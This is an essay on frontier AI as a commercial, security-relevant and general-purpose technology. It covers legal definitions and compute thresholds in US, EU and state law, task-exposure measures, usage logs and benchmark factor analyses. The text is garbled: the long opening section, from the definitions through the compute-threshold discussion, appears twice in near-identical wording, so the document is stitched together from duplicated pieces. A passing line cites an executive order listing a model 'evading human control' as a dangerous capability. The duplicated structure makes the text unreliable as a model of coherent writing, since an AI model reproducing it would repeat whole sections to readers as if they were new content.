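# Frontier AI as a commercial, military and general-purpose technology, and how the weight of each property changes as it develops

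## What do economic value, security relevance and generality mean for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In 2026, most of these are large language models. A developer trains such a model to predict a huge body of text and code, then trains it further to solve problems, write software and act as an assistant. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build frontier models. They sell access to businesses and the public, and some also supply armed forces and intelligence agencies. Frontier AI is therefore a commercial product, a matter of national security and a tool with unusually many uses, and the weight people give to each of these has shifted as the technology has developed.

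Which models count as frontier changes quickly. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7; by October Anthropic was offering Opus 5.5. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed size or amount of computation, and adds that its boundary also depends on the tools and permissions a model has. "Frontier AI" therefore refers to different models in 2023 and 2026, though the older models keep their abilities after they stop counting as frontier.

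### One model, three properties

Economic value is what a technology adds to output or welfare, whether the gain goes to its maker, its users or others. Security relevance is how much the technology changes what states, armed forces, spies, criminals or terrorists can do to one another or defend against. Generality is the range of tasks a model can do and of sectors where it is useful.

A single model can have economic value, security relevance and generality. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as a "general-purpose" model. It can draft a contract, and by the time of the announcement it had also found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic calls this strength a direct result of the model's broader skill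 with code, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws.

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The revenue from these sales is only part of the model's economic value. One of the flaws had been in FFmpeg for 16 years, and many programs use FFmpeg to play video. Once the maintainers fixed it, everyone who runs those programs was a little safer, though almost none of them had paid Anthropic anything. Economists call this an externality, which is a gain or loss for people other than those who make the decision.

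The security relevance of the same discovery depends on who makes it. Anthropic gave the model to some fifty organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their systems. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was apparently using it for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. In either case, the thing to measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with their other tools. Finding a flaw that any free scanner would catch adds almost no uplift. Finding the FFmpeg flaw does count, because automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

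Generality is easy to confuse with being a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions in the sectors that use it. A model can be very general on the day it is released without yet meeting any of these conditions.

The three properties come apart more clearly away from the frontier. A model that works only on genetic sequences is narrow and may earn little, yet could help somebody design a pathogen. A customer-service chatbot may earn a good deal and matter to no general. At the frontier they tend to rise together because they share a cause, which is broad skill at reasoning and code. That is also why a developer cannot simply leave out the dangerous part: much of what makes Mythos good at attacking software is what makes it worth buying. (None of this yet makes a model a strategic asset, which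 in Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's sense also requires spillovers that favour one nation and that firms or military bodies will not handle well alone.)

### Size and salience

Salience is the weight that a property has in a named actor's decisions, which is separate from how large the property is. The actor must be named because parts of one government can treat the same model differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although its parent, the Department of Defense, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off. The military was widening its use of the company's tools while arguing in court that using them threatened national security. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access to the model,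 though this does not mean it had no interest. Saying that the US government thought the model important for security would be true but would explain almost none of these differences.

Priorities differ even more when groups outside government are included. A developer has to weigh sales against the harm a release might do, while its investors mostly look at revenue and costs. A defence ministry thinks about what a rival could do with the same model. Many voters will first think about AI when they wonder how it will affect their jobs.

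Some scholars go further and treat importance as wholly a matter of framing. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, adopts the political scientist Casier's idea that the line between vital and routine issues is a "subjective categorization in political discourse". But Max also accepts that framings depend partly on material conditions. This qualification is needed because, if salience were only framing, measuring what models can do would not help predict how governments will behave. Salience does not simply follow size either, since the Pentagon and the NSA disagreed about Mythos.

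A property can become more salient because it grows. In Anthropic's results on CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Mythos Preview scored well above Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model at the time. A property can also become more salient because somebody discovers or demonstrates that it was already there. These causes are hard to separate in practice because new models arrive together with demonstrations of what they can do. One check is to run the older model on the same software. If it finds the same flaws, the ability to find them isn't new, even if the attention is.

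An actor's aims can change while the technology stays the same. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made safe and secure AI its leading principle. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but the revocation did not change how safe existing models were. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by describing American leadership in AI as a source of "national and economic security and dominance".

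Finally, attention to one property can crowd out attention to another, because ministers and summits have limited time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes international meetings on AI that turned from safety to "sovereignty, investment, and adoption", followed by renewed attention to risk as new capabilities appeared. This looks like crowding out, though a change of aims would produce much the same record. Later behaviour should distinguish the two, because an actor who was distracted, unlike one who has stopped caring, should return to the neglected property once the competing one recedes.

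### Two clocks

Frontier progress is how fast the best model improves. It can speed up or slow down without a matching change in diffusion, which is how fast a fixed capability, such as finding that OpenBSD flaw, spreads to more users.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, measures frontier progress with an index that combines many tests. The best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before, with the faster pace starting in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

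The usual measure of diffusion is how far the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind the frontier. Semafor puts the lag at less than a year. Developers also widen access themselves. Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, and on 6 October it opened a programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. The lag and the access dates show when models become available, but a hospital or an army may take much longer to put one to use.

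The timeline a government should track depends on the threat. A government that fears a well-funded rival state should track when frontier models first gain a capability, while one that wants to protect hospitals from ordinary criminals should track when that capability becomes widely available.

### How laws combine the properties

Lawmakers have had to turn these ideas into tests that a company can apply to its own models, and they have given the models covered different names. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats "general-purpose AI", "frontier AI" and "dual-use foundation models" as labels for one class, whereas *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says the legal phrases are not synonymous, even if they address the same problem. The second view is right about the law, because the tests use different criteria.

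Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the term "dual-use foundation model". Dual-use means having both civilian and military, or both helpful and harmful, applications. To meet the definition, a model had to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, "national economic security" or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control. The definition mentioned the economy only as something a model might damage. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards.

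Danger is hard to establish before a model exists, so the order's reporting duties instead applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences. For most companies, the test was therefore training compute alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order was revoked and describes a newer category, the "covered frontier models" of Executive Order 14409.

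The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that can perform many distinct tasks (quoted in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*). Stricter duties apply if the model also poses "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, partly based on its number of users. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives a rationale for considering how widely a model is used: people rely more heavily on more capable models, so failures do more harm. On that reasoning, a model can pose a systemic risk without any military use.

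California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model by breadth, and a frontier model as a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must assess "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model might contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers frontier models regardless of how dangerous they are.

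The revenue test is meant to spare smaller firms. It counts a company's total income, not what any model adds to the economy, so a developer that gave away a very useful model and earned little would stay below the threshold.

Two other states have copied this scheme. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Both laws apply from 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

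All of these laws rely on training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute used to be a decent proxy. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training took 90–99% of the total compute, and more compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training stages and from training one model on another's output.

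A fixed compute threshold therefore errs in both directions. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that number. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, when many of them will be far from the frontier. The threshold also already misses models it should cover, which I would call the more serious error if the aim is to catch dangerous models.

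## What do economic value, security relevance and generality mean for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable broadly usable AI models at a given date. In 2026, most of them are large language models. A developer trains such a model to predict a huge body of text and code, then trains it further to solve problems, write software and act as an assistant. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, work at this level. They sell access to businesses and the public, and some also supply armed forces and intelligence agencies. Frontier AI is therefore a commercial product, a matter of national security and a tool with an unusually wide range of uses, and the weight people give each of these has shifted as the technology has developed.

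The set of models that count as frontier changes quickly. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and by October Anthropic was offering Opus 5.5. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed size or amount of computation, and adds that its boundary also depends on the tools and permissions a model has. Statements about "frontier AI" from 2023 and 2026 therefore concern different models, though a model keeps its abilities after it drops out of the category.

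### One model, three properties

Economic value is what a technology adds to output or welfare, whether its maker, its users or others receive the gain. Security relevance is how much it changes what states, armed forces, spies, criminals or terrorists can do to one another and what they can defend against. Generality is the range of tasks a model can do and the range of sectors where it is useful.

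A single model can have all three properties. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as a "general-purpose" model. It can draft a contract, and it had also found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic says this strength is a direct result of the model's broader skill with code, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it.

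Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. This revenue is only part of the model's economic value. One of the flaws the model found had been in FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to play video, for 16 years. Once the maintainers fixed it, everyone who runs those programs was a little safer, and almost none of them had paid Anthropic anything. Economists call this an externality, a gain or loss that falls on people other than those who make the decision.

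The security relevance of the same kind of discovery depends on who makes it. Anthropic gave the model to some fifty organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their systems. The US National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was apparently using it for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. The measure in either case is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with their other tools. Finding a flaw that any free scanner would catch provides almost no uplift, but finding the FFmpeg flaw does count, because automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

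Economists call a technology general-purpose when it is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Generality alone does not make a model a general-purpose technology, because a model can be very general on the day of its release, before any of this has happened.

The three properties come apart more clearly away from the frontier. A model that works only on genetic sequences is narrow and may earn little, yet could help somebody design a pathogen. A customer-service chatbot may earn a good deal and be of no interest to an army. At the frontier they tend to rise together because they share a cause, which is broad skill at reasoning and code. That is also why a developer cannot easily leave out the dangerous part: much of what makes Mythos good at attacking software is what makes it worth buying. (None of this yet makes a model a strategic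 asset, which in Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's sense also requires spillovers that favour one nation and that firms or military bodies will not handle well alone.)

### Size and salience

Salience is the weight that a property has in the decisions of a named actor, which is different from how large the property is. The actor has to be named because parts of the same government can treat the same model differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview although its parent department, the Pentagon, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off. The military was widening its use of the company's tools while arguing in court that using them threatened national security. Two days later another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had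 no access to the model, though this doesn't mean it had no interest. It would be true that the US government thought the model important for security, but that would explain almost none of these differences.

The differences are wider still outside government. A developer has to weigh sales against the harm a release might do, while its investors mostly look at revenue and costs. A defence ministry, by contrast, thinks about what a rival could do with the same model. Many voters will first think about AI in terms of how it affects their jobs.

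Some scholars treat importance as largely a matter of framing. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) adopts the political scientist Casier's idea that the line between vital and routine issues is a "subjective categorization in political discourse". But Max also accepts that material conditions influence framing. He has to, because if importance were only a matter of framing, measuring what models can do would not help predict how governments will behave. Capabilities alone don't determine importance either, since the Pentagon and the NSA disagreed about Mythos.

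A property's salience can change because the property grows or because somebody discovers or demonstrates that it was already there. Growth is the cause when a new model is more capable. In Anthropic's results on CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, Mythos Preview scored well above Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model at the time. The two causes are hard to separate because new models arrive with demonstrations of what they can do. One check is to run the older model on the same software. If it finds the same flaws, the demonstration drew attention to a capability that already existed.

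An actor's aims can change while the technology stays the same. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 listed safe and secure AI as its first principle. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which did not change how safe any existing model was. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by presenting American leadership in AI as a source of "national and economic security and dominance".

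Finally, attention to one property can crowd out attention to another, because ministers and summits have limited time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes international meetings on AI that turned from safety to "sovereignty, investment, and adoption", even as new capabilities were renewing attention to risk. That looks like crowding out, though a change in the participants' aims would look much the same. Later behaviour can help distinguish the two, because only an actor who was distracted should return to the neglected property once the competing one becomes less pressing.

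### Two clocks

Frontier progress is how fast the best model improves, while diffusion is how fast a fixed capability, such as finding that OpenBSD flaw, spreads to more users. The two speeds don't necessarily change together.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, measures frontier progress with an index that combines many tests. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

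Diffusion is often measured by how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind the frontier. Semafor puts the lag at less than a year. Developers also widen access themselves. Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, and on 6 October it launched an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Both cases concern when a model becomes available, and a hospital or an army may take much longer to put it to use.

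Which kind of AI progress a government should watch depends on the threat it faces. A government that fears a well-funded rival state should watch what the most advanced models can do, while one that wants to protect hospitals from ordinary criminals should watch how soon those capabilities become widely available.

### How laws combine the properties

Lawmakers have had to turn these ideas into tests that a company can apply to its own models, and the terms they use vary. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats "general-purpose AI", "frontier AI" and "dual-use foundation models" as labels for one class, whereas *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that the legal terms are not synonymous, even if they address the same problem. The terms are distinct in law because their tests use different criteria.

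Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the term "dual-use foundation model". Dual-use means having both civilian and military applications, or both helpful and harmful ones. To meet the definition, a model had to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, "national economic security" or public health. The definition mentioned the economy only as something a model might damage. Its examples of dangerous tasks were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition.

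A model's danger is hard to establish before the model exists, and the order's reporting duties used training compute as a stand-in. They applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For most companies, the test was therefore training compute alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records the order's revocation and describes a newer category, the "covered frontier models" of Executive Order 14409.

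The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality" and can perform many distinct tasks, as quoted in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*. Stricter duties apply if the model also poses "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based partly on its number of users. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives a rationale for considering how widely a model is used: people rely more heavily on more capable models, so failures do more harm. By that reasoning, a model can be a systemic risk without any military use.

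California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a foundation model by its breadth (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers models regardless of how dangerous they are, but large developers must assess "catastrophic risk", the possibility that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

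The revenue test is meant to spare smaller firms, not to measure economic value. It counts a company's entire income, regardless of how much any one model adds to the economy, so a developer that gave away a very useful model and earned little would stay under the threshold.

Two other states have copied this scheme. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same compute and revenue thresholds in Illinois. Neither law takes effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large developers, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes.

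All of these laws use training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute used to be a decent proxy. When the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training took 90–99% of the total compute, and using more compute reliably produced a stronger model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training stages and from training one model on the output of another.

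A fixed compute threshold therefore covers too few models at first and too many later. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that number. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and many of those will be far behind the frontier by then.

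The threshold also makes the opposite error of missing frontier models, which is more serious for a law about catastrophic risk. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, which McCandlish expects to burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

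The test is easier to fix in Europe, where the Commission can amend the threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes. Developers are also discussing other measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. This measure is also incomplete, because it leaves out the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

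### The objection to "dual-use"

Max argues that the phrase "dual-use" obscures a dispute over which use defines the technology. The term comes from export control, where it suggests a product with one legitimate purpose and some unfortunate side uses. But for a state that builds AI for intelligence or war, those uses are the purpose. Max would therefore divide artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or beyond human level across many fields, into commercial "low-AGI" and state-grade "high-AGI", each with its own builders, oversight and pace.

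Mythos fits that division badly, since the NSA was using a model that Anthropic had also given to Apple. The point about a contest is more convincing. Sexton connects the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to autonomous weapons, and both sides could agree that the models have military uses while disagreeing over who sets the terms. Definitions can settle part of such a contest without drawing attention. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government". Qiao and colleagues call military applications an important part of AI safety governance but exclude them from their study. Someone who read only those two documents would think frontier AI was a civilian technology whose main risks were crime and accidents.

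## How general-purpose is frontier AI?

The three criteria for a general-purpose technology (wide use, continuing improvement and complementary inventions) come from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who apply them to electricity and information technology, add that the improvement should keep lowering users' costs.

Electric vehicles are a useful contrast because they matter a great deal and still fail this test. They have changed the car industry and reduced demand for oil, and they keep improving as batteries get cheaper. Farms, hospitals and post offices all buy them. But all of these buyers use them to move people or goods, and most of the inventions that electric vehicles have prompted, such as fast chargers, serve the same purpose. Wide use therefore has to mean many different functions as well as many kinds of customer.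 (The lithium-ion battery, which also powers phones and drills and stores electricity for the grid, has a better claim than the car.)

Frontier AI meets the improvement criterion most clearly. Besides the acceleration that Epoch AI measured, newer models often do the same work faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task.

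Complementary inventions exist too, though they cluster in a few sectors. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) already pointed to Casetext's legal research tool and GitHub's coding assistant. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. People in law, software and mathematics work mainly with text and symbols. Eloundou and colleagues expected language models to help much less in farming, mining and manufacturing.

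Wide use is the hardest criterion to judge, because researchers measure it in several ways that give quite different pictures.

### Exposure

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, estimated how many work tasks a language model could speed up. They took the tasks from O\*NET, a US database that describes 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scored E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if the model would need additional software built on it, and E0 otherwise.

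The scores give three measures of an occupation's exposure:

- α is the share of tasks that scored E1.
- β is the E1 share plus half the E2 share. The half weight allows for the investment that the extra software requires.
- ζ is the E1 share plus the whole E2 share.

Using β, the study found that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. A model alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of all tasks. With extra software, the share rose to 47% by the human ratings and 56% by GPT-4's. Most of the measured exposure therefore depended on software that developers had yet to build.

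The totals are also more reliable than the individual labels. Humans and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on which tasks were E1, but each put about 15% of tasks in this category, and two raters who picked that many at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. The raters also knew little about many of the occupations, and the study didn't weight tasks by their importance to the job, which is why barbers were rated as fairly exposed.

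An invented occupation shows how the calculation works. A lettings officer looks after flats for a housing association and has ten tasks:

| Task | O\*NET-style label | Score | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tenants' emails | core | E1 | 3 |
| Write adverts for flats | core | E1 | 1 |
| Draft the newsletter | supplemental | E1 | 1 |
| Match applicants to flats | core | E2 | 5 |
| Reconcile rent records | supplemental | E2 | 3 |
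| Schedule repairs | supplemental | E2 | 3 |
| Check references | supplemental | E2 | 2 |
| Inspect flats | core | E0 | 10 |
| Show flats to applicants | core | E0 | 8 |
| Settle disputes in person | core | E0 | 4 |

If every task counts equally, α is 3/10 = 0.3, β is (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.5 and ζ is 7/10 = 0.7. But Eloundou and colleagues usually gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. The six core and four supplemental tasks then have a total weight of 16, with 5 each for E1 and E2 tasks. This makes α 5/16 = 0.31, β 7.5/16 = 0.47 and ζ 10/16 = 0.63. Measured by β, lettings officers are then no longer in the group with at least half their tasks exposed.

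None of these numbers depends on how long the tasks take. The three E1 tasks fill 5 of the officer's 40 hours, so a model that halved the time they take would save 2.5 hours, or about 6% of the week. If only a quarter of lettings officers used a model, only for email, and each saved 1.5 hours a week, the saving would be less than 1% of the whole occupation's working time. β would still be 0.47, as it would be if nobody used a model.

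A task can therefore be exposed without anyone using AI for it. An employer may forbid staff to put tenants' data into a chatbot, or nobody may have built the software for matching applicants to flats. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when people would adopt the technology. Their rule counts a task as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half, but only trials with real workers can establish the actual saving. But their raters judged the models of early 2023. A model that can operate a computer by itself would presumably move some tasks from E2 to E1, so the old figures probably understate what is technically possible now.

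### Job adverts, patents and actual use

Eloundou and colleagues describe work by Goldfarb and colleagues that used job postings to judge whether machine learning was a general-purpose technology. If hospitals, banks and shipping firms all start to ask for the same skill, the technology has probably spread beyond the sector that makes it. This method works better for technologies that need specialists, because a law firm that buys an AI assistant for its existing lawyers may never post an advert that mentions AI.

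Patent data come closer to measuring the criterion about complementary inventions. One standard measure is 1 − Σs², where s is each technical field's share of the later patents that cite an invention. The result is 0 if all the later patents are in one field, and 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8 if they are spread evenly over five. Other researchers match the text of patents to descriptions of work tasks. Both methods miss inventions that firms keep secret or publish as open code, and both count patents that nobody uses.

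Usage logs come closest to measuring wide use directly. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was and whether it was for work. One of its reports drew on a million conversations from February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, down from 24% three months earlier. Anthropic also found that in about 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been done with Claude.

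Some of the fall from 24% to 19% may come from programmers changing products rather than from broader use. Anthropic reports that coding was moving from the chat service to automated workflows that businesses run through its programming interface. If a large category leaves the chats, the rest will look more varied even if nobody has found a new use. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had also appeared in earlier samples, so people were probably spreading their use more evenly across known tasks.

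The 49% figure is a share of jobs and doesn't measure how many people in each job use Claude. Lettings officers could count towards it even if only a small minority of them used Claude for three of their ten tasks. A student's request for help with a balance sheet may also count as evidence that accountants use Claude, because the logs record the task but are usually not enough to confirm the person's occupation. The logs also cover only one company's customers.

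Transcripts of AI use include activities that occupational data leave out. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes requests for sleep advice that peak around 5 a.m. and a surge of tax questions near filing deadlines. Anthropic had by then added a survey because transcripts can't show how AI affects people's work outside their sessions.

These measures support the claim that AI is used for many functions in many occupations, but they are much weaker evidence of how deeply it is used. In an earlier report, Anthropic found that early use was concentrated in a few regions and tasks, which it described as typical of new technologies. Productivity gains usually arrive late, partly because firms are slow to reorganise.

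### Use and ability

All of this concerns generality of use, meaning how many different things people do with a technology, rather than generality of ability, meaning how many different things it can do well. A spreadsheet has little general ability, since it mostly does arithmetic on a grid, but people use it in nearly every office. A model that could do most desk work would have the opposite profile if its owner used it only for internal research.

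The economic definition of a general-purpose technology depends on use, but ability matters more for judging what a model might do next, including in areas where nobody has tried it. Researchers usually study how general this ability is by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines how scores on twelve benchmarks correlate, using a public leaderboard from July 2026. The leaderboard covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and the benchmarks ranged from academic knowledge and scientific coding to simulated professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

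The next step is to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of one, so the total variance is 12. Zhu's largest eigenvalue was 9.53, so one number per model captures 79.4% (9.53/12) of the variation in the table.

This share is mostly a restatement of the average correlation. If p benchmarks all had the same correlation r with one another, the largest eigenvalue would be

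1 + (p − 1)r.

With p = 12 and r = 0.79, this gives 9.69, close to what Zhu found. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the result would be 1, and the best single number would capture only a twelfth of the variance.

Zhu compared the eigenvalues with those from random tables of the same size to decide how many factors to keep. The largest was far above the random cut-off of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so only one factor passed. Zhu then fitted a factor model, which splits each score into a part shared across benchmarks and a part unique to that benchmark. In a three-factor version, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance.

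*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data came from the same leaderboard, so its support is only partly independent. Results differ with other data and other rules for deciding how many factors to keep. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a study of 29 models in which the leading factor explained 33% of the shared variance, and Zhu cites another study that extracted eight factors from 44 benchmarks.

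A large common factor is weaker evidence of general ability than it sounds, because it describes how models differ from one another. An ability that every model lacks has no effect on it. Twelve arithmetic tests given to a range of pocket calculators might produce a very large common factor even though the calculators can only do arithmetic.

A table that mixes old and new models will also show high correlations simply because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for it cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the estimate is very uncertain, and the true drop could be zero.

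For someone who just wants to predict how a model will do on a new test, one number still goes a long way. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of economically useful work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors raised this to 81%. (The advantage of the three factors reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse.)

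### Uneven performance

A single capability score can leave out differences between models that matter a lot to a user. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models on a single scale and accept that this is a simplification. They cite an analysis by Burnham that found a second component, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with the same overall score could differ a good deal on this component, so an architect and a programmer would have good reason to choose different models.

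Some evidence suggests that profiles have also become less uniform. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Up to early 2024 one component explained as much as 92% of the variance, but this fell to about 64% as reasoning models appeared. The paper concludes that scaling has made models more specialised and not more general, which goes further than the evidence supports. If a model gets better at everything but improves fastest at mathematics, the correlations can fall while general ability rises. Zhu's higher figure, from different benchmarks and more recent models, is also a reason not to assume a steady decline.

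At the end of 2026, the unevenness is easy to see in single models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on operating a computer. The two scores aren't on a common scale, but few people who can do such mathematics find ordinary software harder. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves very hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted.

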